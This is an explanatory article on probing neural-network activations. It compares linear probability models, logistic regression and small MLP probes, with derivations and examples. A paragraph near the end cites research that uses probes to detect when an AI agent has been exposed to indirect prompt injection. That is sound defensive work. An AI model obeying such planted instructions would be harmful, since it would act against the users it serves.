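# Comparing linear, logistic and small neural-network probes to test whether activations hold information linearly

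## What is a probe, and what is comparing three kinds of probe meant to show?

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a larger neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations hold, for instance whether a language model's activations can be used to predict that a sentence is false. Many studies fit more than one kind of probe to the same activations. One such comparison uses a linear probability model, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The first two rely on a weighted sum of the activations, whereas the neural network can combine them in more complicated ways. Researchers therefore treat differences in how well the probes predict the label as evidence about the form in which the larger network holds the information.

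### Layers, activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one piece of an input, is an activation vector of length d. In a toy classifier d may be 64, and in large language models it is several thousand. Each activation vector is also a point in d-dimensional space, so a thousand inputs give a thousand points. Finding out what information a layer holds then means examining how these points are arranged, such as whether those from true sentences are separate from those from false ones.

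Most language models today are transformers. As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a transformer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token gets a starting vector, learned during training, which the layers then update using context. The vector for "bat" may at first partly represent both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

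Transformer layers do this by addition. A running vector, the residual stream, passes through the whole model at each token's position. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes two updates in turn and adds each of them to the stream. Attention supplies one update, bringing in material from other positions, and a feed-forward block supplies the other, transforming each position on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as a sum:

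h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Applying the formula layer by layer shows that h(ℓ) is the starting vector plus everything the layers up to ℓ have added. What an early layer added can therefore remain in the stream many layers later, even if no later computation depends on it. Researchers who probe language models typically take their vectors from this stream, at a chosen layer and token.

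### Training and scoring a probe

In a 2024 experiment that Keller and Eisenmann recount, for example, Bürger and colleagues fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, and saved the activation vectors from its intermediate layers. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from a vector whether the statement that produced it was true. After some preprocessing, the classifier for layer 12 correctly classified 94% of the test statements.

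Training adjusts the probe's weights while the language model stays frozen, so the probe measures the activations without changing them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

A probe on a wide layer has many weights, so it can fit its training examples by memorising their quirks. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would mean nothing. Researchers therefore set some of the data aside before training and compute the score, called a held-out score, on that part alone. The split needs care when examples resemble one another. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, several questions about each picture. They split the data by picture,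 so that no picture appeared in two parts, with 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for the final test. Where data are scarce, cross-validation lets every example serve as a test case once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) ran six rounds of training on 1,128 prompts, holding out a different sixth each time.

Accuracy, the share of examples that a probe labels correctly, is misleading when one label is rare. If 90% of the examples are negative, a probe that labels every example negative is right 90% of the time. *One axis and two features*, a walkthrough of a puzzle about a small text classifier, reports the AUC (area under the curve) instead for this reason. The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positive examples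 the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative examples 0.5 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of labels, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the probe's cut-off between positive and negative doesn't affect it.

### Where the practice came from

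Probing began in neuroscience. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces it to studies such as Cox and Savoy (2003) and Kamitani and Tong (2005), which trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity to recover what a person was seeing. A typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small cube of tissue, whereas researchers can read every number in an artificial network exactly.

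Several groups applied the idea to artificial networks around 2016. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks and called these classifiers probes. Over the next few years, language researchers widely used probes to test whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

The preference for linear probes also has a precedent in brain research. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists used only linear decoders because they thought a weighted sum best approximated what a downstream brain region could read out. The reasoning for using a linear probe on a network layer is similar. If a weighted sum recovers the label, later layers could also recover it with little computation.

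### Present, linearly accessible, used

A good held-out score invites several conclusions of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers the label from the activation vector. Very little follows from that. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the activity of the retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Neuroscientists call this trap "decoding from the retina".

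Linear accessibility is a stricter condition, because a weighted sum of the activations has to recover the label on new data. Alain and Bengio explained the difference with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file in hexadecimal digits contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. They also cited the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it. Yet when they trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the deepest block they measured. Information about the label could not have increased along the way, so the error fell because the deeper layers held that information in a form that a linear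 probe could use more easily.

A network uses information when its later layers draw on it to produce the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the formation of a representation, which runs from the input to the activations, from its use, which runs from the activations to the output. A probe examines only the formation. In a study by Fedzechkina and colleagues, models had to say whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was in a picture. Probes on the residual stream also recovered the colours, sizes and materials of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, although the models had not been asked about them. Barez and colleagues describe such information as possible leftovers from earlier processing, which a representation can hold even if no later step uses them.

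Reports of probing results easily slide from claiming that information is accessible to claiming that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* uses a logistic probe to predict which of six levels of cognitive difficulty a prompt belongs to, and takes success at a layer to indicate that later components can read the signal. Testing whether they do read it requires experiments that alter the activations and observe the effect on the output.

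### Linear separability in four points

Activation vectors with only two numbers are enough to show the exact meaning of "linear" here. The first number is 1 if a feature a is true of the input and 0 if it is false, and the second encodes a feature b in the same way. Every input then lands on one corner of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1).

A vertical line halfway across the square separates the two corners where a is true from the two where it is false. A horizontal line halfway up does the same for b. Both labels are linearly separable, meaning a straight boundary divides the positive examples from the negative ones. For each label, there are weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c such that w₁x + w₂y + c is above zero for every positive point (x, y) and at or below zero for every negative one. With d numbers instead of two, the line becomes a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, and the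 sum has d weights.

The label "a XOR b" is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Its positive points, (1,0) and (0,1), are at opposite corners, and its negative points, (0,0) and (1,1), are at the other two. No line can separate the positive points from the negative ones. The positive points require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The negative points require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0 and so contradict the first result. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

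The two numbers still determine the value of a XOR b, and a boundary made of two parallel lines, with the positive corners between them, separates the points perfectly. XOR is therefore the standard small example of a label that is present in the vectors but not linearly accessible. In real activations, the points usually overlap and no boundary of any shape classifies them all correctly, so researchers compare how well different boundaries do on held-out data.

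### How researchers usually read the scores

The three probes use different methods to predict a label from an activation vector. The linear probability model fits an ordinary least-squares regression to labels coded 0 and 1 and treats the output as a probability. Logistic regression also computes a weighted sum but treats it as the log-odds of the label. The neural-network probe, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), puts one or two small hidden layers between the vector and the prediction. The probe gap is the difference between the MLP probe's held-out score and the logistic regression's.

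The table pairs each pattern of scores with the conclusion readers commonly draw from it. Each conclusion goes beyond the scores and needs testing.

| Pattern of held-out scores | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| All three probes score alike, well above chance | The network holds the information linearly |
| Logistic regression scores above the linear probability model | The information is partly non-linear, since a curve fits it better than a straight line |
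| The neural network scores above both linear probes | The network holds the information in a non-linear form |
| All three probes score at chance | The activations do not hold the information |

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model short sentences that placed objects above, below or beside one another, then trained linear and non-linear probes to recover the spatial relation. The linear probes were almost perfect and matched the non-linear ones, so Tehenan and colleagues inferred that the model encodes the relations linearly.

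The text classifier in *One axis and two features* detects eight simple properties of a text, such as whether it is a question or mentions food, each with over 95% accuracy. On the 64 activations of one hidden layer, logistic and neural-network probes both reached an AUC of about 0.99 or higher for seven of the properties. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the logistic probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while the neural-network probe scored 0.987. The walkthrough concludes that the layer encodes this property non-linearly.

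Some researchers use the size of the gap between a neural-network probe and a linear probe to measure how non-linear an encoding is. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) do this explicitly in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*. Their labels were continuous quantities, so they scored probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the amount of reverberation in white noise, the linear probe scored 0.95 and the neural network 0.97, and they called the encoding nearly linear. For the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, the linear probe scored −0.06 on a large set of music recordings and the neural network 0.84, and they put this quantity in a non-linear class. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026)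 similarly uses neural-network probes to measure information present in some form and linear probes to measure what a linear readout could extract.

When every probe does badly, researchers tend to infer that the information has been lost. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, keeps little trace of spatial relations in the last layer of its caption vectors. Replacing logistic regression with a neural network raised the score there only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a probe given only the caption's words, without their order, reached 0.359. The paper takes this to mean that the vector no longer holds the relation, even in a non-linear form. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict a language model's rate of success at a problem before it starts to answer, is more cautious. When the model reasoned at greater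 length, the neural-network probes lost more of their accuracy than the linear ones, which the paper reads as a sign that the signal may have become less accessible altogether.

None of these experiments match the table's second row, because each compared only one kind of linear probe with non-linear ones for any given label. That row applies only when a researcher fits both kinds of linear probe to the same label and logistic regression does better.

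## How do the linear probability model and logistic regression differ if both are linear?

The two probes differ in how they turn a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, and in how heavily they penalise different errors during training. Either difference can change a probe's score, but both probes still have linear decision boundaries. A higher score for logistic regression is therefore not evidence that the network stores the information non-linearly.

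In the formulas below, x is an activation vector, w is a list of d weights, w·x is the weighted sum, c is the constant each probe adds to this sum, and y is the label, 0 or 1.

### Least squares on labels of 0 and 1

The linear probability model predicts p = w·x + c. Training chooses the w and c that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − c)², as small as possible. This sum is a quadratic function of the weights, so solving one set of linear equations gives its minimum. Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training vectors, each with an extra 1 at the end for the constant, and let the list y hold their labels. Then the solution is

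β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where β contains the d weights followed by c. Nothing in the model keeps p between 0 and 1, so some predictions may be impossible as probabilities.

The inverse in the formula doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than weights, which is common when a layer has several thousand activations. Infinitely many choices of w then fit the training labels equally well. A ridge penalty solves this by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which changes the solution to

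β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, usually with a zero in the place belonging to c. For any λ above zero the solution is unique, and a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero.

Papers often call this model a "linear probe". Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fitted it to activations from 25 language models with λ = 0.01, giving each possible label its own column of zeros and ones. Their neural-network probe minimised a different loss, cross-entropy, so the two probes differed in their training loss as well as in the boundaries they could draw.

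### Logistic regression

Logistic regression applies the weighted sum to the log-odds of the label, the logarithm of the probability that y is 1 divided by the probability that it is 0:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + c

Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c)), an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 2 mean about 0.88.

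Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. A positive example to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. At the minimum, the weights satisfy

Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0

Least squares leads to the same equation, but there pᵢ is a weighted sum, so the equation is linear in the weights and can be solved directly. In logistic regression pᵢ contains an exponential, and no general formula gives the weights. The computer starts from some set of weights, often all zero, and adjusts them repeatedly to lower the loss. The loss is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), so the search cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest one.

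The logistic loss may have no minimum, though. Suppose a layer had a single activation x, with label 0 at the values 0, 1 and 2 and label 1 at 3, 4 and 5. A probe with log-odds k(x − 2.5) classifies all six examples correctly for any positive k. Its total loss is 0.74 at k = 2 and about 0.0001 at k = 20, and it keeps falling as k grows. Whenever a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights and bias lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

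The direction of w still converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method, very slowly approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while turning it slightly. A researcher who stops training later will therefore get more extreme probabilities from nearly the same boundary.

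This problem is common in probing. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RAPTOR* that labelled activations from language models are often nearly separable, because the vectors have many dimensions and the examples are few. A ridge penalty restores a finite solution here too, but its strength affects the probe's accuracy. Across six models and six datasets, tuning a logistic probe's penalty on validation data, rather than fixing it in advance, raised the average accuracy over layers by 3.5 percentage points. Both probes were logistic regressions on the same activations, so two linear probes can differ by that much even when the loss function and the geometry are the same.

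### Two flat boundaries

If each probe predicts label 1 when p exceeds 0.5, the linear probability model switches labels where w·x + c = 0.5, and logistic regression where w·x + c = 0. Both boundaries are flat surfaces, and changing the cut-off only shifts them parallel to themselves. The S-curve makes the probability change nonlinearly as x moves away from the boundary, but leaves the boundary flat.

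The curve doesn't change the ranking of the examples either, since it always rises as the weighted sum rises. Two linear probes whose weights point in the same direction therefore have the same AUC, even if their constants and formulas for p differ. Their accuracies can still differ, because the constant sets where the boundary lies.

An example with one activation shows how the probes can disagree about probabilities and agree about everything else. Let the two labels be equally common, and let the activation follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around −1 for label 0 and around +1 for label 1. Dividing one normal density by the other gives true log-odds of exactly 2x, so with enough data logistic regression recovers the true probabilities. For least squares, the slope is the covariance of x and y, 0.5, divided by the variance of x over both classes together, 2. The fitted line is

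p = 0.5 + 0.25x

This line gives 0.75 at x = 1, where the true probability is 0.88, and 1.25 at x = 3, where the true probability is 0.998. About 16% of inputs lie below −2 or above 2, where the line gives values below 0 or above 1, which can't be probabilities.

Both models nevertheless cross 0.5 at x = 0, so they assign the same label to every input and are both right 84.1% of the time. Their AUCs are also equal, at 0.92. They differ only on scores that use the probabilities themselves, such as mean squared error, which is 0.125 for the line and 0.112 for the curve. Someone comparing those errors might conclude that a "non-linear" fit was better, although both probes found the optimal boundary, which is the single point x = 0.

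Unequal class sizes can also make the accuracies differ. With the same two normal distributions but only one example in ten positive, the true log-odds become 2x − 2.2, which puts the logistic boundary at x = 1.1. The least-squares line reaches 0.5 only at x = 2.2. Accuracy is then 93.0% for logistic regression and 91.1% for least squares, barely better than the 90% from labelling everything negative. Least squares correctly identifies only 11% of the positive examples, compared with 46% for logistic regression. The AUC is still 0.92 for both, and moving the least-squares cut-off to its prediction at x = 1.1 would remove the difference in accuracy.

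### One extreme activation

If the largest value in the six earlier examples with a single activation changes from 5 to 50, the examples with label 0 have activations of 0, 1 and 2, and those with label 1 have activations of 3, 4 and 50. Any threshold between 2 and 3 still separates the labels perfectly.

A least-squares line always passes through the point given by the average x and the average label. The average x has moved from 2.5 to 10, and the average label is 0.5 because half the labels are 1. The line therefore equals 0.5 at x = 10, which is the probe's decision boundary. The probe predicts 0.40 at x = 3 and 0.42 at x = 4, so it gets both examples wrong and classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression places its boundary between 2 and 3 and classifies all six correctly.

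Squared error causes this because it penalises a prediction for being too far on the correct side. A line that crossed 0.5 at x = 2.5 with a slope of 0.5 would classify every example correctly, but it would predict 24.25 for the example at 50, whose label is 1. The squared error on that example alone would be about 540, while the flatter line that misclassifies two examples has a total squared error of 1.1. Under cross-entropy, a positive example with very high log-odds adds almost nothing to the loss, so the example at 50 has almost no effect on the boundary.

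The two extra correct answers come from one extreme value, not from non-linear storage. Language models do produce such values. Li and Subramani report activations near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rescaling the activation doesn't help, since unpenalised least squares produces the same predictions in any units. Capping the extreme value at 5 would move the cut back to 2.5 and make the two probes equally accurate.

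Logistic regression is less sensitive to extreme examples than the linear probability model. When an extreme example is on the wrong side of the boundary, its cross-entropy loss grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the boundary, while squared error grows with the square of that distance. Such an example can still move the logistic regression boundary a long way.

### The direction least squares chooses

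With one activation, a linear probe can only choose where to cut. With thousands, it must also choose a direction, and least squares chooses one that statisticians already knew from another method. Write m₀ and m₁ for the average activation vectors of the two classes and δ for their difference, m₁ − m₀. Let S be the within-class scatter matrix, which records how much each activation varies inside the classes and which activations vary together. It equals the pooled within-class covariance matrix times a number. With n₀ negative and n₁ positive examples out of n, the least-squares equations reduce to

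Sw = (n₀n₁/n)(1 − w·δ)δ

Everything to the left of the final δ is a single number, so multiplying both sides by S⁻¹ shows that w is proportional to S⁻¹δ.

This is the direction of R. A. Fisher's 1936 linear discriminant. Projecting the data onto it separates the class averages as much as possible relative to the spread within the classes. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, derives the equivalence and shows that it holds for any two numbers used to code the labels and for any class sizes. It also holds with a ridge penalty, which replaces S with S + λI. Only the constant differs from Fisher's usual choice, which places the boundary midway between the two averages, and the two constants agree when the classes are equally large.

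The formula also shows how extreme values can lower the AUC. If one activation usually separates the labels well but takes a few enormous values, its entry in S is huge. Inverting S then gives that activation very little weight, so the probe relies on other activations that may separate the labels less well.

For some data, logistic regression finds the same direction as least squares. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove this for two normal distributions that share a covariance matrix and whose averages lie symmetrically about zero, given unlimited examples. As in the example with one activation, the true log-odds are then linear, and their weights are proportional to S⁻¹δ. *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers* (2021) also notes that the least-squares, Fisher and optimal directions coincide under a shared covariance matrix. When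 the covariances differ, the true log-odds of normal classes are curved, so neither probe can match them. The logistic regression fit then depends mainly on examples near its boundary, while the least-squares fit also depends on those far away.

The two methods can also give the same predictions when there are far more activations than examples. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, studied linear models with normally distributed inputs. With enough extra dimensions, the smallest weights that fit every label exactly also leave the widest margin, so minimising squared error and minimising logistic loss by gradient descent lead to the same predictor. Real activations may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, particularly when most of their variance lies in a few directions, but the result is still a reason to expect small differences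 between the two probes on wide layers. Muthukumar and colleagues also cite an extensive comparison by Rifkin (2002), in which regularised least squares classified about as well as a leading margin-based method.

### The difference-of-means probe

A still simpler linear probe leaves out the S⁻¹ and uses w = m₁ − m₀, so training it only requires computing two averages. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), for instance, scores each vector by its weighted sum along this direction and compares the result with logistic regression.

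The difference of means is the best direction for normally distributed classes if, within each class, all activations have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Otherwise, a probe that uses it can be much less accurate than other linear probes. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the sum of a signal (+1 or −1, depending on the label), shared noise with standard deviation 2, and private noise with standard deviation 0.5. The second is the shared noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first activation, so the difference-of-means probe gives the second no weight and is right 69% of the time. Least squares and logistic regression, which are also linear and receive the same activations, learn to subtract the second from the first. This cancels the shared noise, and they are right 98% of the time.

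Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated text in three language models and three datasets, using about 4,000 activations per layer. Averaged over the nine combinations, the difference of means reached an AUC of 0.834, Fisher's discriminant with a regularised covariance matrix reached 0.920, and logistic regression with a ridge penalty reached 0.952. Regularised least squares and regularised Fisher discriminants give the same kind of direction, so the 0.032 gap between the last two scores approximates the gap between a linear probability model and logistic regression. Lee, Seo and Lim suggest that it may reflect activations that are not normally distributed, or the effect of the ridge penalty.

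Another of their results shows how strong that second effect can be. When they whitened the activations, a linear transformation that makes them uncorrelated and equally variable, before fitting the same penalised logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. When the covariance matrix has an inverse, whitening is reversible and leaves the same flat boundaries available, but it changes which weights count as large and so which boundaries the penalty favours.

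Marks and Tegmark defend the difference of means as a way to find the direction that represents truth. If truth and an unrelated feature lie along directions that aren't at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from the unrelated feature. The tilt helps classification but moves the weights away from the direction of truth. Difference-of-means directions were also more stable when Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training examples, changing less on average across layers than logistic ones did.

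### When the class averages coincide

The difference between the class averages, δ, also determines whether a linear probe can learn anything about the label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing a concept from activations, proves that the class averages are equal if and only if no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. Equal class averages are equivalent to every individual activation having zero covariance with the label.

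The proof in one direction uses the convexity of the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a set of predictions is at least as large as the loss at their average. Because the probe is linear, its average output is w·m₁ + c for the positive examples and w·m₀ + c for the negative examples. If m₀ = m₁, these averages are equal, so always predicting that shared value would do at least as well as the probe.

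The converse follows from the equation Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0, which both models satisfy at their minimum. The best constant guess is the share of positive examples. Setting every pᵢ to this share satisfies the equation only if the averages m₀ and m₁ are equal. If they differ, a small step from the constant guess in the direction of δ lowers the loss.

Fitted without a penalty to the same examples, the two linear probes therefore either both give a constant output or neither does. For the XOR label, with all four corners of the square equally common, both classes have mean (0.5, 0.5), so both probes predict 0.5 everywhere. If least squares fails to detect a label because the class means are equal, logistic regression will fail too.

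The theorem also limits what a probe's failure can show. Removing the difference of means from the activations makes the class averages in the training data equal, so a logistic probe fitted to those data must give the same output for every input, however the rest of the signal is arranged. Lee, Seo and Lim found that this removal lowered the AUC to 0.499 and took this as confirmation that the direction is necessary, but the scores would have become constant anyway. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about LEACE, noting that a linear probe scores an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit the removal.

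The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. If the label is 1, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count as equally correct, and predictions of 0.49 and 0.01 count as equally wrong. In the XOR example, a straight line can classify three of the four corners correctly, even though no linear probe can improve on a constant guess in squared error or cross-entropy.

The disagreement can be much larger. For example, a single activation might be 0 for ten negative examples, 1 for nine positive examples and −9 for the tenth. Both classes average 0, so least squares and logistic regression both predict 0.5 for every example. Yet a cutoff of 0.5 on the activation classifies 19 of the 20 examples correctly, and using the activation itself as the score gives an AUC of 0.9. He and colleagues also warn that other linear scores can still be useful when equal averages make the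 fitted probe useless. If both linear probes perform at chance, there may still be a good flat boundary that minimizing either loss doesn't find.

Conversely, Muthukumar and colleagues describe settings in which a least-squares solution classifies new examples well even though its squared error is about as bad as that of a constant guess. A study therefore can't meaningfully compare one probe's accuracy with another's loss.

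### What a lead for logistic regression does test

For a label with two values, comparing AUC, accuracy and squared error helps identify why logistic regression did better. If the AUCs and accuracies match but logistic regression has lower squared error, the likely reason is the shape of the probability curve. If the AUCs match but the accuracies differ, the probes' decision thresholds fall in different places, and the researcher should check class balance and extreme values. If the AUCs differ, the weights point in different directions. Extreme activations, unequal spread within the two classes or mismatched penalties can all cause this without a curved boundary.

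The two probes can also differ when labels have more than two values. Suppose three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a single activation. Least squares with a separate 0/1 target for each class fits the middle class with a flat line at one third. The lines for the outer classes cross at that height somewhere between those classes, and everywhere else one of them is higher, so the probe never clearly predicts the middle class. Logistic regression extended to three classes can predict it by placing a threshold on each side. This problem is smaller in wide layers, where class averages seldom fall on one line.

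Some researchers instead number the classes and predict the number by regression. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) does this for the CEFR scale, which grades language learners from beginner to proficient, and also fits a logistic probe that treats the levels as separate classes. The regression assumes that the levels are evenly spaced along one direction. The logistic probe can use a different direction for each level, so if it performs better, the levels could be unevenly spaced or not lie along a single line.

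### Why use the linear probability model at all?

Speed is the strongest argument for the linear probability model. Once the computer has inverted XᵀX + λI for a layer, testing another label on the same examples takes only a matrix multiplication, whereas logistic regression has to start its search again. Cross-validation is also faster because it doesn't require refitting. Let H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that turns the true labels into the fitted predictions. If the model fitted to all the data makes an error eᵢ on example i, a model fitted without that example would make an error of eᵢ / (1 − Hᵢᵢ) on it. Treder describes the version for larger held-out groups and reports speed-ups of up to 10,000 times, depending on the ratio of activations to examples.

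The difference in speed matters most for a study that fits thousands of probes, for example to repeat a test with randomly shuffled labels. For an ordinary experiment, logistic regression is fast enough. Lee, Seo and Lim needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to score every layer of a model using 5,000 examples.

The linear probability model also has a unique solution whenever the inverse exists, even if the classes separate perfectly. Its weights stay finite, and there is no stopping time to choose. Logistic regression needs a penalty to guarantee a unique, finite solution.

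The linear probability model's coefficients are also easy to read. A weight of 0.02 means that raising that activation by 1, with the others fixed, raises the predicted probability by two percentage points, whatever the input. In logistic regression, the same weight means that this change adds 0.02 to the log-odds, and the effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. But neither kind of weight shows which activations contain the information. In the example with shared noise, both probes give the second activation a large negative weight, although that activation on its own contains no information about the label.

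## What can a small neural network read that a linear probe cannot?

A small neural network can recover labels that depend on how features combine, such as whether exactly one of two features is true, because its decision boundary can bend, while those of linear and logistic probes are flat. The network also has far more weights and is harder to train, so it sometimes scores lower than logistic regression on the same activations. Probes of intermediate flexibility, such as quadratic ones, help show what kind of curved boundary is needed to separate the classes.

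### One hidden layer

A neural-network probe with m hidden units starts by computing m different weighted sums of the activation vector x. It replaces every negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and adds up the results using another set of weights:

score(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Here ReLU(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The S-shaped curve from logistic regression turns the score into a probability, and training again minimises cross-entropy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used this kind of probe to predict words' parts of speech, with one score for each part of speech. A second version had two hidden layers.

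Without ReLU, the score would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum of the activations. ReLU makes each hidden unit zero on one side of a flat surface and lets it rise steadily on the other, so the slope of the score changes at that surface. Bending the boundary takes at least two hidden units. With one, the score can only rise or only fall as w₁·x grows, so it crosses the cut-off at most once and the boundary stays flat.

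### Building XOR by hand

Two units are enough for XOR, the label that no single line can separate. With features a and b coded as 0 or 1, the score is

ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score rises to 1 as a + b goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as a + b reaches 2. It is above 0.5 when a + b is between 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the two parallel boundary lines needed for XOR.

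In a real layer, a and b can each be spread across several activations. If the weighted sums p·x and q·x recover them, both hidden units can use the weights p + q, with constants of 0 and −1. A third unit extends the method to the XOR of three features, which is true when an odd number of them are true. If s is the sum of the three features, ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 when s is 0, 1, 2 and 3.

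### Why the network can still score lower

A ReLU network with two or more hidden units can reproduce any logistic probe exactly. If s is the probe's score, two hidden units with opposite weights can compute it, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s. Without a regularization penalty, the network's lowest possible training loss is therefore no higher than that of logistic regression. If a trained network performs worse, the cause is the training or the limited data, not the geometry of the activations.

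One possible cause is overfitting, since a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a better held-out score. Another is that the network's loss isn't convex, so training can end at poor weights, depending on the initial weights.

A ridge penalty also affects the two probes differently. For logistic regression with a weight vector of length L, the penalty is λL². The two-unit copy can enlarge its output weights and shrink its input weights without changing the score, and its smallest possible penalty is 4λL. The same λ therefore gives the network a larger penalty than logistic regression when L is below 4 and a smaller one when L is above 4.

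In practice, a small neural network can perform worse than a linear probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used probes to detect whether an AI agent had been exposed to malicious instructions planted in outside content. At four layers, the linear probes had held-out AUCs between 0.948 and 0.972, while the neural networks had AUCs between 0.892 and 0.947. The paper concludes that extra non-linear capacity doesn't help in this setting. But all the probes shared one learning rate and trained for ten passes through the data, so other training settings might have narrowed the difference.

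*Activations as Features* (2025) found a similar pattern with probes that graded essays written for prompts not in the training data. Across three language models, networks with 256 hidden units roughly matched linear probes on overall quality and content but did markedly worse on other traits. The networks may have learned patterns specific to the training prompts.

The same architecture can also help with one label but not with a closely related one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested 256-unit networks on a GPT-OSS model that reasoned at length. The network predicted whether the majority answer from five attempts would be correct with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. Its larger loss of accuracy came when predicting the model's success rate as a continuous number. The paper attributes this loss to a less accessible signal, which could lower both probes' scores but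 couldn't by itself make the network score below the linear probe, because the network can represent any function the linear probe can.

### Width, depth and regularisation

Each extra hidden unit adds one more possible crease and d + 2 parameters: d input weights, a constant and an output weight. At d = 4096, a network with 64 hidden units has 262,273 parameters, including a final constant, while logistic regression has 4,097. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous boundary, but it can also memorise arbitrary labels.

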